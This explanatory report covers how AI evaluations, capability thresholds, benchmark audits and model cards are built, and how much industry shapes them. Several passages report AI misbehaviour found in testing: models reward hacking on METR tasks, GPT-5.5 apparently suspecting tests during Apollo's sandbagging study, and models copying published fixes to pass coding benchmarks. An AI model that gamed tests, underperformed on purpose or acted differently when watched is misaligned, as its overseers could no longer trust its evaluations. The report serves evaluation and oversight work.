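# How AI evaluation standards, dangerous-capability taxonomies and model cards are made with industry input

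## Evaluation standards, capability taxonomies and model cards, and who writes them

Before an AI company releases a new model, it usually tests whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. An evaluation measures what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its protections work. Companies decide what to evaluate using a capability taxonomy, an agreed list of safety-relevant abilities sorted by kind and level. They publish the results in a model report, which can be a model card or a longer system card.

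Companies, government institutes, academics and standards committees have begun to write common rules for this work, and the companies whose models fall under the rules write much of them. These companies have the models and employ many of the people who know how to test them. So for each rule it matters who wrote it, what the companies contributed and what kept the result independent of them. An evaluation is independent when the tested company does not influence its methods, findings, publication or payment.

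### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can troubleshoot laboratory work, so it writes 100 test questions. (The methods in this example are real, but the developer and its scores are invented.) The concern is that someone with a little training in biology might try to grow a dangerous pathogen, fail at the bench and ask a chatbot why. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, calls mapping such paths to harm "risk modelling". Its paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argues that without this step nobody can translate a test result into an assessment of risk.

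Biologists write the questions. Each one describes a failed experiment with a harmless organism and asks what to change. Open questions show more of what the model knows than multiple-choice questions do, but they are harder to score, so the biologists also write a rubric for each question listing what a correct answer must contain. The developer now has a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare models.

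Engineers then put the questions to the model, and they have considerable freedom in how they do this. The software around a model during a test is called its harness, and consists of the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules. With a plain prompt and no tools, the model gets 41 of the 100 questions right. It gets 57 right after the engineers improve the prompt, let it search the scientific literature and let it pick its best answer from five attempts at each question. Drawing out a model's best performance in this way is called elicitation, and it can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of tasks. The AI Security Institute concedes that it has a long way to go before it could claim to elicit the most that a determined user could get out of a model. Scores can also come out too high if the engineers tune their prompts on the same questions that they later count,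 so the institute keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and testing.

A second language model, called an "autograder", marks the answers against the rubric. Human experts mark a sample of the same answers, and the developer adjusts the autograder until its marks agree well enough with theirs.

A score of 57 means little without a comparison, so the developer gives the questions to working biologists, who average 50. This expert baseline also depends on choices, such as whether the biologists have internet access, how much time they get and whether they have a reason to try hard. Experts with a search engine and a free afternoon will score higher than experts with two minutes per question, and a higher baseline makes the model look less alarming.

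The developer had also set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability chosen in advance at which it will add protections or hold back the model. Its threshold was "equal to or above the expert average", and the model's score of 57 per cent was above the experts' 50. That score is uncertain, however. If each answer is marked right or wrong, a score $p$ on $n$ independent questions has a standard error of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which here is 5 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 47 to 67, so the model's true level could be a little below the experts'. With the plain harness, the model would not have reached the threshold. A developer that decides which harness to use and how to treat uncertainty after seeing the scores can do so in its own favour. The AI Security Institute therefore writes down its methods, scoring and expected form of results before it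 gets access to a model, and aims eventually to define in advance which results count as above each threshold.

The release decision comes next. The institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone and uses them as a first tier, which takes a few days. If the results are worrying, it does one or two weeks of partly manual work. If the worry persists, specialists spend several weeks red-teaming the model, which means trying to get harmful help out of it. The slowest method is an uplift study, which measures how much better people do a harmful task with a model than with the means they already have. One group works with the model and another with web search only, and the uplift is the difference between their results. The invented developer, with three weeks until launch, skips the uplift study, adds a filter that blocks dangerous questions about biology, and releases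 the model.

The model report condenses all this into one sentence, which gives the model's score on an internal test of laboratory troubleshooting as 57 per cent, against an expert baseline of 50. It omits what the harness was, how long the experts had, and that the model scored 41 per cent with a different setup.

The test may also lack construct validity, meaning that it may not measure the ability it claims to measure. Someone can write a good paragraph about a failed cell culture and still be unable to rescue one. Scores may also be inflated by contamination, which occurs when test items or answers were in the training data or could be found during the test. The search tool in this harness makes the second route quite plausible. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, pointed out that a developer might deliberately train a model to pass an outside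 audit, and compared this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They suggested that developers and auditors keep some tests private. The invented developer wrote its own 100 questions, so somebody else would have to write a held-out set, which consists of test items kept from developers so that models cannot be fitted to them.

### What a test measures, and who runs it

The laboratory test measures capability properly only when the model's protections are switched off, because a model that refuses all 100 questions scores zero, whatever it knows. A safeguard test measures how well the finished product's filter and trained refusals hold up against someone trying to get past them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes "maximal capability" from "safeguard" evaluations in this way in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*.

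Tests of propensity measure how a model tends to behave when it has a choice, for instance whether it resists being shut down or pursues goals that nobody gave it. Shevlane and colleagues call these alignment evaluations and expected them to be the hardest to build. A capability test succeeds once it finds the capability, but showing that a model will behave well requires evidence from a very wide range of situations. A model that can tell a test from real use might also behave well only in the test.

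Any of these tests can be first-party, run by the developer itself, or third-party, run by an outside organisation. Shevlane and colleagues saw no substitute for first-party testing, since a company's own researchers know how it built the model and have deeper access to it. The AI Security Institute argues that outside evaluators can check a company's claims without a conflict of interest and may choose to look at risks that the company did not. But the company controls much of what the institute says it needs to test well: a version of the model without refusal training, the ability to switch off safeguards and fine-tune the model, talks with the company's own testers, enough time before release, and a promise not to log the institute's questions. The institute also considers the science too young for outside tests to certify that a model is safe.

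### How the common rules began

Much of this vocabulary was in place by May 2023, when Shevlane and colleagues published "Model evaluation for extreme risks". The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. It proposes that evaluation results inform decisions about training, release and security, as well as reports to outsiders. ARC Evals, a non-profit team that later became METR, had already done such evaluations on a small scale, testing OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release. Of the paper's 21 authors, 13 gave Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic as their affiliation. The paper recommends that developers take part in standard-setting, and also that governments make external audits mandatory for highly capable models.

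On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

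The wording gave the companies wide discretion. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that include its home government "as appropriate". It considers results from independent evaluators, again as appropriate, and explains "how, if at all" outsiders take part in its risk assessments. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitments and said regulation would have to accompany them.

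Voluntary promises warranted caution. Four developers had agreed in autumn 2023 to let the British institute test models before release, but three had not yet done so by April 2024, according to a Politico report from that month cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The institute later carried out several such tests. Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments by February 2025, and MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 12 of the 20 companies had published a safety policy by December 2025, ten months after the deadline the original 16 had accepted.

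### From best-practice notes to law

The Seoul signatories also committed to contribute to "emerging best practice" and international standards, and to take them into account. Such rules vary widely in how binding they are.

A best-practice note is a non-binding document in which an organisation describes how it works, or how it thinks others should work, in the hope that they will copy it. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy is one example.

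No one has to run a common benchmark, but once rivals publish their scores, a developer that omits its own invites questions. The benchmark fixes the tasks and the scoring but may not specify the harness, which made a 16-point difference in the invented example.

A reporting checklist specifies what a developer should disclose about a test but leaves the choice of test to the developer. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the main items: the system tested, its tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. Such a checklist would have required the invented developer to mention the literature search and the five attempts.

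Formal standards come from committees with fixed voting rules. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which handles AI jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are national standards bodies. A new project needs a simple majority of the members that participate in the relevant committee, and at least five of them must nominate experts. These experts, who can include company engineers, form a working group and write drafts until they reach consensus. They act as independent experts, not as national delegates. The committee then comments and votes, and the draft goes to all ISO members for a three-month vote. To pass, it needs two-thirds of the committee's participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. A final two-month vote has the same thresholds. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC also send drafts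 to a public enquiry and then to a formal vote by national bodies. Their joint AI committee draws on industry, academia, charities, and groups representing interests such as those of consumers.

This process takes years, and the standards that the European Union's AI Act relies on were late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional step. They asked for a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, and they allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. Objections raised at the enquiry would then be deferred to the next edition. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members saw this as a danger to consensus. The first standard to appear, EN 18286, did go to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according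 to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

EN 18286 also shows how a voluntary standard acquires legal weight. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks a finished standard against the AI Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. This makes conformity assessment, a formal check that a product or organisation meets a written standard, much simpler. Digital Policy Alert dates the citation of EN 18286 to 14 October 2026. The standard covers quality management at companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, so it does not explain how to test whether a general-purpose model can help with weapons.

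ISO/IEC 42119-8, on the testing of generative AI, is closer to that subject. Singapore proposed it, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts on benchmarking* (2026), and ISO lists it as still under development. One contributor is MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks and is helping to define what a good one is.

The most binding of these rules is a code tied to a law, such as the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its Measure 8.1 requires developers to assign four responsibilities for risk within the company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Even this needs interpretation, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a legal analysis of that one commitment, with a checklist of first steps for developers.

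### Why companies and governments want common rules, and the difficulty with them

The Frontier Model Forum observes that current evaluations differ substantially in methods, purpose and terminology. If one developer reports 57 per cent on its own laboratory questions and another reports 60 per cent on different ones, nobody can tell which model is more dangerous. Each developer has also paid biologists to write questions and answer them to set a human baseline, work the two could have shared. OpenAI says that evidence should be reusable when different organisations build the model, the infrastructure and the application. A firm that builds a product on another company's model could then rely on existing tests.

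The companies that know the models best also gain from lenient rules, which is a problem even if they act in good faith. Suppose the invented developer sat on a committee and proposed that everyone run the laboratory test with a plain prompt and no tools. It could reasonably argue that a plain setup is cheap and easy for others to reproduce. But its model would also score 41, safely below the threshold, and few people outside the company could know about the score of 57.

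## Who has the knowledge to build which tests

Engineers at the invented developer raised their model's score from 41 to 57 because they knew how to set the model up. Its biologists knew which experiments fail and why. Neither group would know what a hostile state's weapons scientists have already tried, because governments classify that information. A good test may need all of this knowledge, and no single organisation is likely to have it all.

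### Four ways to build a test

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) tries to work out which organisation should build which test. Its 15 authors include academics, a researcher at the British institute, a former OpenAI engineer and a biologist from SecureBio, which builds tests of biological misuse and has its own rules for working with companies. The paper describes four arrangements.

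A government institute can build the test alone. This lets it use classified information, keep the work secret and stay independent of AI companies, but it is expensive and doesn't help other test builders grow. The institute can also hire outside experts and build the test with them, which adds specialised knowledge but requires more coordination. Alternatively, a government, a foundation or an AI company can give a grant to an outside group, which then works independently. Several groups can then try experimental methods and replicate each other's results, but the funder sees less of how they made the test, so its quality is harder to judge. An AI company can also build the test itself, voluntarily or because a law requires it. This is cheap and draws on a lot of expertise, but the company is then designing the test used to evaluate its own work.

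Thurnherr and colleagues set out eight criteria in their memo for choosing between these, though they promise nine in the abstract. Four concern the risk: how rare the necessary expertise is, whether the work needs classified information, how urgent the test is, and how much depends on the builder wanting to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model the builder needs, what the test costs to develop, what technical skill it takes, and how easily someone else can verify that it works.

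Deciding who should build a test means first identifying who is capable of building it, then asking who among them is suitable. Suitability depends on speed and independence, and independence matters more when the risk is more serious. If a capable builder's interests conflict with the public's, it also matters whether a public body would notice that the test did not work, and how soon. Company-built tests are much easier to accept when a public body would notice quickly.

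The memo adapts a framework from *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024). As Thurnherr and colleagues summarise it, that paper compared nine auditing regimes and found that public bodies, or private auditors they appoint, tend to do more of the auditing where risks are high and information is sensitive. But too much public involvement may make a regime less efficient.

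### Sorting two tests

The memo's main example is a test of whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon using information that is already public. The proposed method, an uplift study, needs no classified information and little technical skill. Ordinary access to the model is enough unless the developer plans to release its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Users could then fine-tune the model, so the testers would have to do the same. The test also needs biology expertise, which is scarce. Few people are good at building biosecurity tests, but any organisation that can recruit them can build this one.

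Several independent builders working in parallel are better suited to this test, because the harm could be enormous and the routes to it are many and uncertain. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that public bodies should fund a number of third parties, and perhaps also require companies to build some tests that others can verify. If the test instead covers detailed instructions for an advanced weapon, and the testers need deep access to the model, the builder may also need classified information, so they give the job to government institutes.

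The memo's assumption that an uplift study is fairly cheap to develop, since it involves no long technical process, looks weak. The AI Security Institute says studies with human participants take a lot of time, need very careful design, and are not practical to run for every capability of concern. If so, few third parties can run them without a large funder, and AI companies are among the largest funders available.

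The memo has no example of a long agentic task, in which a model works by itself for many steps with software tools, but its criteria can be applied to one. If the task is to break into a simulated company network, plenty of security engineers outside AI companies could design the network, and an ordinary office network involves no state secrets. But the test is expensive, since a single attempt may use tens of millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). It also requires a good harness, which engineers improve by watching one particular model fail, changing something and trying again. Thurnherr and colleagues note that this makes it harder to build a test without access to that model. The capable builders are therefore the developer, a well-funded government institute and a few specialist groups such as METR.

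The developer would be fastest, but its results would be hard to verify. An outsider can't tell from a low score whether the model is weak or the test harness is poor, and a public body might take months to find out. This suggests that an outside body should write the tasks, fix the scoring and run the test, while the developer explains how to get the best out of its model. The outside body would still have to trust that the explanation is complete.

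### What companies know about elicitation

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published on 29 May 2026, mainly advises evaluators to decide what claim they want to support before they choose a harness. It distinguishes three kinds of claim.

The right test setup depends on which of three claims the evaluator is testing. To show that a model can do a certain thing at all, the evaluator should use the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would have. To show that one model outperforms another, the evaluator should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and give both models the same harness, or the same few harnesses chosen in advance. To show that a model's safeguards withstand attack, the evaluator should use the strongest attack that the relevant adversary could mount. A plain common harness is good for ranking models,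 but a developer that used it to show that a model *cannot* do something dangerous would be claiming more than the test supports.

OpenAI gives the example of compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of a long working session as it grows. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness included compaction, so an evaluator who left it out would have underestimated the model. A developer learns this kind of thing by using its model every day.

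A test's token budget also affects its result. OpenAI reports that in one of the AI Security Institute's tests on simulated networks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the top of the range, so the result is a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success where evaluators can measure it over repeated attempts. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds independently with probability $p$, an attacker who keeps trying until one succeeds will pay $c/p$ on average. A model that succeeds once in 50 attempts scores only 2 per cent, but at $20 an attempt, a break-in would cost an attacker about $1,000 on average.

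Good elicitation can also produce scores that are too high. Models sometimes reward hack, which means they get credit by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given level of reliability, measured by how long the task would typically take a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. After people reviewed the successful runs and found that some were reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI cites this as good practice. Companies know the most about getting high scores out of a model, but an outside evaluator like METR can tell whether the model did the work if it has the transcripts and carefully reviews them.

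Outside evaluators need the transcripts as well as the answers. Apollo Research, for example, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it had reason to think that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning traces, the record of its intermediate thinking, showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test in 52 per cent of these runs, against none in the comparison runs. Apollo would have had a more reassuring result from the answers alone. OpenAI says METR and Apollo have used its reasoning traces in evaluations since GPT-5, so this evidence depends on the company agreeing to provide it.

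### A company's own harness as the minimum

OpenAI also asks outside testers of its models' capabilities to use Codex, its coding agent, as a "common floor". They may use something stronger, but OpenAI asks them to run at least one baseline through Codex rather than testing only through a stripped-down connection to the model.

There is a good technical case for OpenAI's advice to test its models in Codex. Many users reach the models through Codex, and a test that gives a model a weaker harness than ordinary customers use will miss some of what it can do. In tests for dangerous capabilities, the advice also goes against OpenAI's short-term interest, because a stronger harness makes the model look more dangerous.

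For ordinary capabilities, companies have the opposite interest. High coding scores help sell models, and a harness that every evaluator has to run becomes a standard product. In its advice on comparisons, OpenAI also names Codex CLI, the open-source command-line version of Codex, as a possible common harness for models from different companies. The know-how argument is weaker there, because OpenAI's engineers know how to get the best out of OpenAI's models but have no special knowledge of Anthropic's or Google's. A rival could reasonably object to having its models compared using a harness that OpenAI designed.

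For its public dashboard, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, instead runs every model in the same simple harness. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses Terminus-2, which offers a command line and no special tools. This favours no company, though it may understate what all the models can do.

How much the choice of harness matters depends on the tasks. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three openly available models on 642 coding tasks in three harnesses, none made by the models' developers. The harness accounted for only 0.3 per cent of the variation in whether a run succeeded. The model accounted for 2.7 per cent, the task for 32 per cent, and most of the rest was variation from one run to the next. For two of the models, the success rate differed by only 0.9 and 1.7 percentage points between the best and worst harness.

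That is evidence against treating every score as an artefact of its harness. But the third model, Inkling, scored 84.1 per cent in one harness and 91.6 in another, a difference of 7.5 points. In the simplest harness, Inkling trailed GLM-5.3 by only 5.7 points, so a careless choice of harness could matter more than the choice between those two models. The tasks also had a limit of 50 minutes and the models solved most of them, so memory features that help on very long jobs had little chance to affect the scores. The experiment also did not test an OpenAI model in both Codex and a neutral harness, which is the case at issue. Evaluators could test a model in both harnesses and publish both scores. OpenAI's advice allows for this because it accepts a fixed set of harnesses for comparisons.

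OpenAI hopes its recommendations will inform national and international standards. The American standards institute NIST has its own guidance in this field, AI 800-2. OpenAI's recommendations do not cover tests of propensity, and the company says more work is needed on how a harness affects those tests.

### Two audits of a shared coding test

Companies also know a lot about where tests go wrong, because they run them constantly and review the failures. OpenAI's work on a family of coding benchmarks shows how useful this knowledge can be.

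The original SWE-bench (2023) uses problems that programmers had reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. Hidden tests from the real fix check whether the change works. OpenAI found many of these problems unfair, so it had experts review 1,699 of them, three per problem, and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark had a safety use from the beginning. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) says that the ability to complete software tasks was a key part of the "Medium" level for model autonomy in the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

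By early 2026 the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had stalled at around 80 per cent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed. Others checked for features that the problem did not specify. In one case, the tests covered three bugs but the problem described only one.

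The 138 problems were the ones a strong model kept failing, so 59.4 per cent is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. That share of the 138 is 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. If a model could solve none of those 82 honestly, its highest honest score would be about 84 per cent, slightly above the 80.9 per cent the best model had reached.

OpenAI also checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem about what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. The strict tests had been lowering scores and memorization had been raising them, but nobody knew how large either effect was. OpenAI stopped reporting its results on the benchmark, urged other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor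 from the data company Scale AI.

*SWE-Bench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name, says that a professional engineer reviewed every problem. In July 2026 OpenAI checked the 731 public problems, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. Agents built on Codex investigated each one and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken, or 27.4 per cent of the public set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and counted 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI put the share at roughly 30 per cent and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, about five months after making it.

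OpenAI designed both audits, chose the problems, recruited the engineers and, in the second, relied on its own agents. It names no outside reviewer for either. The first audit examined a benchmark that OpenAI had curated itself. A finding that tests reject correct answers is convenient for a company whose models are failing those tests. But OpenAI also reported contamination in its own model and publicly reversed its own advice, which suggests that it was not looking only for favorable results.

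Outsiders have since reached similar conclusions. The research group Epoch AI labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* and uses 484 of the 500 problems. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to grade the tasks in SWE-bench Pro and found 461 of the 731 good enough for its purposes. In the most extensive review, Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI had 23 engineers spend 404 hours on SWE-bench Pro. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66 per cent of the total. Many of the repairs were to the grading software rather than the problem itself, so this figure and OpenAI's 30 per cent measure different things.

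The repairs also provide a fairly direct test of whether flaws in the tasks had caused the models' failures. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 tasks whose instructions they had corrected. Before the corrections, 18 of these had not been solved by any model. Afterwards, all the leading models solved 15.

Outsiders also drew attention to models copying existing solutions, a fault that makes models look better than they are and is not among the four main categories in OpenAI's second audit. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' recorded history. Dan and colleagues describe a leading model that solved 351 tasks by copying the published fix from the code-hosting site GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it solved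 only 237 of them.

All of this checking was possible because the 731 tasks are public, so anyone who doubted OpenAI's count could open the same files. If a company announces that a third of the questions in its private test of biological or cyber danger were broken, outsiders have to take its word for it.

### What companies lack

The clearest gap is in secret information about threats. The AI Security Institute says that detailed risk modelling often needs highly sensitive knowledge of specific paths to harm and the people who might follow them, and that state-backed evaluators are in a special position to use it. Thurnherr and colleagues note that some employees of private firms can get security clearances, but that large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector and impossible for the most sensitive material. They also warn against overstating this gap. Many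 useful biological tests measure whether a model can explain a method or troubleshoot an experiment, and writing them doesn't require a clearance.

Companies' lack of specialist biology knowledge is a smaller gap because, unlike state secrets, they can buy this knowledge by hiring virologists or commissioning an outside group. But the supply of experts is limited, and a company's engineers may be unable to tell whether the test questions they bought are any good.

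Hiring cannot make a company disinterested. Outside evaluators can also stop being disinterested if they depend on repeat business from the companies they test. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies negotiate access to models on the evaluators' behalf. For tests that companies build themselves, governments could require a public report and a fuller version for officials, and could make companies register certain safety tests before running them. Under a registration rule, the invented developer would have had to describe its laboratory test before it knew whether the score would be 41 or 57.

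## Model cards, from a research proposal to a legal duty

The hypothetical developer summarized its laboratory test in one sentence of a model report, and no rule required more detail. Researchers proposed the model card in 2018, and California made a version of it compulsory for some developers in January 2026. Throughout that time, developers have written their own reports and largely chosen what to include.

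### The original proposal

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that anyone releasing a trained model should publish a one- or two-page record with it. Eight of the nine authors gave Google addresses, and the ninth, Deborah Raji, was at the University of Toronto.

Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and others later showed that such systems made more mistakes on darker-skinned women. Developers had not documented this, so people learned of it only once the systems were in use. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted developers to report results separately for each group of people and for combinations of groups. They cited a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, in which the judges saw that the company hired women as secretaries and Black people for its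 factories but missed that it hired Black women for neither job.

The proposed card has nine sections. The paper includes a worked card for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What the developer puts there | The smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Maker, date, version, type, licence | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018; a neural network |
| Intended use | Suitable uses and users, and uses to avoid | Finding smiling photos, drawing cartoon smiles; not detecting emotions |
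| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Age and gender; no labels available for race, skin type, camera or lighting |
| Metrics | Measures, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Four error rates, with 95 per cent intervals |
| Evaluation data | Test data and the reason for choosing it | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same for training data, where possible | The training portion of CelebA |
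| Quantitative analyses | Results by group and by combination of groups | Error rates for younger and older men and women |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, mitigations | Faces of public figures only |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps | No data on race or skin type; only two gender classes |

The results for each group were more useful than an average would have been. Let $TP$ be the number of smiles the model finds, $FN$ the smiles it misses, and $FP$ the unsmiling faces it labels as smiling. The false negative rate, $FN/(FN+TP)$, was higher for men as a whole than for women, so the model missed a larger share of men's smiles. The false discovery rate, $FP/(FP+TP)$, was much higher for older men than for any other group, so many of the older men it labelled as smiling were not. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might suit an app that picks out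 fun moments, where a wrongly chosen photo does little harm, but might not suit a diverse group of users.

Model cards were one of several proposals for documenting AI. *Datasheets for Datasets* proposed similar documentation for the data that goes into a model, and took its name from the datasheets that come with electronic components. Its lead author, Timnit Gebru, also worked on model cards. IBM's FactSheets covered a whole AI service and followed the form of a supplier's declaration of conformity, in which the seller itself vouches for the product.

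The maker fills in all of these documents. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its creator's integrity, and that standardisation was unlikely to prevent misleading cards in the near term. They also recommended outside audits. They allowed for trade secrets, and their second example card, for a Google-built model that flags abusive comments, lists its training data as proprietary.

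### From groups of people to dangerous capabilities

The makers of a smile detector can name its wrong uses and count its errors because it has one job, but a large language model has no fixed job. In March 2023 OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4. The document still dealt with bias and privacy, but much of it covered weapons, cyberattacks and whether the model could act on its own, which ARC Evals had tested. It also compared an early version of GPT-4 with the launched version to show what OpenAI's protections had changed.

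The shift also shows in what outsiders now look for. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, 30 of them about the model itself. Those 30 include the risks the developer considered, outside tests before release, how well the protections work, risk thresholds, and measures against theft of the model's weights. None is devoted to results by age, sex or skin type. Earlier editions listed unintended harms such as bias separately from malicious use, but the 2025 edition merged the two.

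With this change, readers lose a fixed point of comparison. Anyone with the CelebA photographs could have rerun the smile detector's tests. But in its system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) reported that extensive safety evaluations had found no significant increase in risk "compared to existing models". To check that conclusion, a reader needs to know how OpenAI tested both the new model and the old ones.

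### Which sections developers leave empty

For models in general, the most thorough evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 models there as of 1 October 2022. They found that 32,111 models, or 42.8 per cent, had cards, and that these models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. They then used software to search each card for keywords that indicate a given section.

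| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers described how they built a model far more often than how well it worked or where it failed. Model-building tools wrote 542 of the 639 environmental impact sections automatically, so the total overstates how often developers wrote about environmental impact themselves. When developers reported test results, they usually gave one figure for the whole test set, a practice Mitchell and colleagues had designed the card to end. The share of cards with each section was falling over time, except for the sections on training and environmental impact.

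These figures predate ChatGPT and come largely from small developers, so they are weak evidence about how OpenAI or Google document their models. A keyword search also doesn't distinguish a careful discussion of limitations from a disclaimer. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2 per cent of the limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as a warning that the model was not for production use.

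Liang and colleagues also tested whether a good card benefits the developer who publishes it. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and was about 600 words long. The team uploaded 26 cards one week and 16 the next, then compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as a comparison group. Downloads rose by 2.2 per cent in the larger batch and 2.4 per cent in the comparison group. In the smaller batch they rose by 29 per cent (95 per cent interval 10.6 to 47.5), while the comparison group showed no significant change.

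The paper suggests that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving 2022 fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, so it doesn't explain why the batches differed. The two results leave open whether cards attract users at all. If they don't, a developer has little commercial reason to spend even 40 minutes on one, and even less to describe its model's failures.

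### A late card and a missing one

The largest developers had promised to do better than this. But Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, while claiming that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The report had still not appeared a week later. Critics pointed to the commitments Google had made to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024.

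Google published its six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and promised a fuller technical report once the model was generally available. In the first version of the card, Google also promised regular reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon", but it removed that promise from the introduction in its 9 May revision. A longer report appeared in late June, according to Fortune (2025). British lawmakers still accused Google of a breach of trust that August. Google replied that the British AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

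That reply does not really answer the complaint. Testing before release protects the public only if the company acts on the results, and without a report nobody outside the company can judge whether it did. For weeks, people deciding whether to use Gemini 2.5 Pro had the benchmark claims but no safety results.

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, which it said beat some of its existing models at programming, without publishing a safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", so there would be no separate system card for it (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). Two days later OpenAI (2025) published a system card for two other models, o3 and o4-mini. A company that releases many variants may reasonably concentrate its safety reporting on the strongest, but OpenAI alone decided which of its models counted as frontier models.

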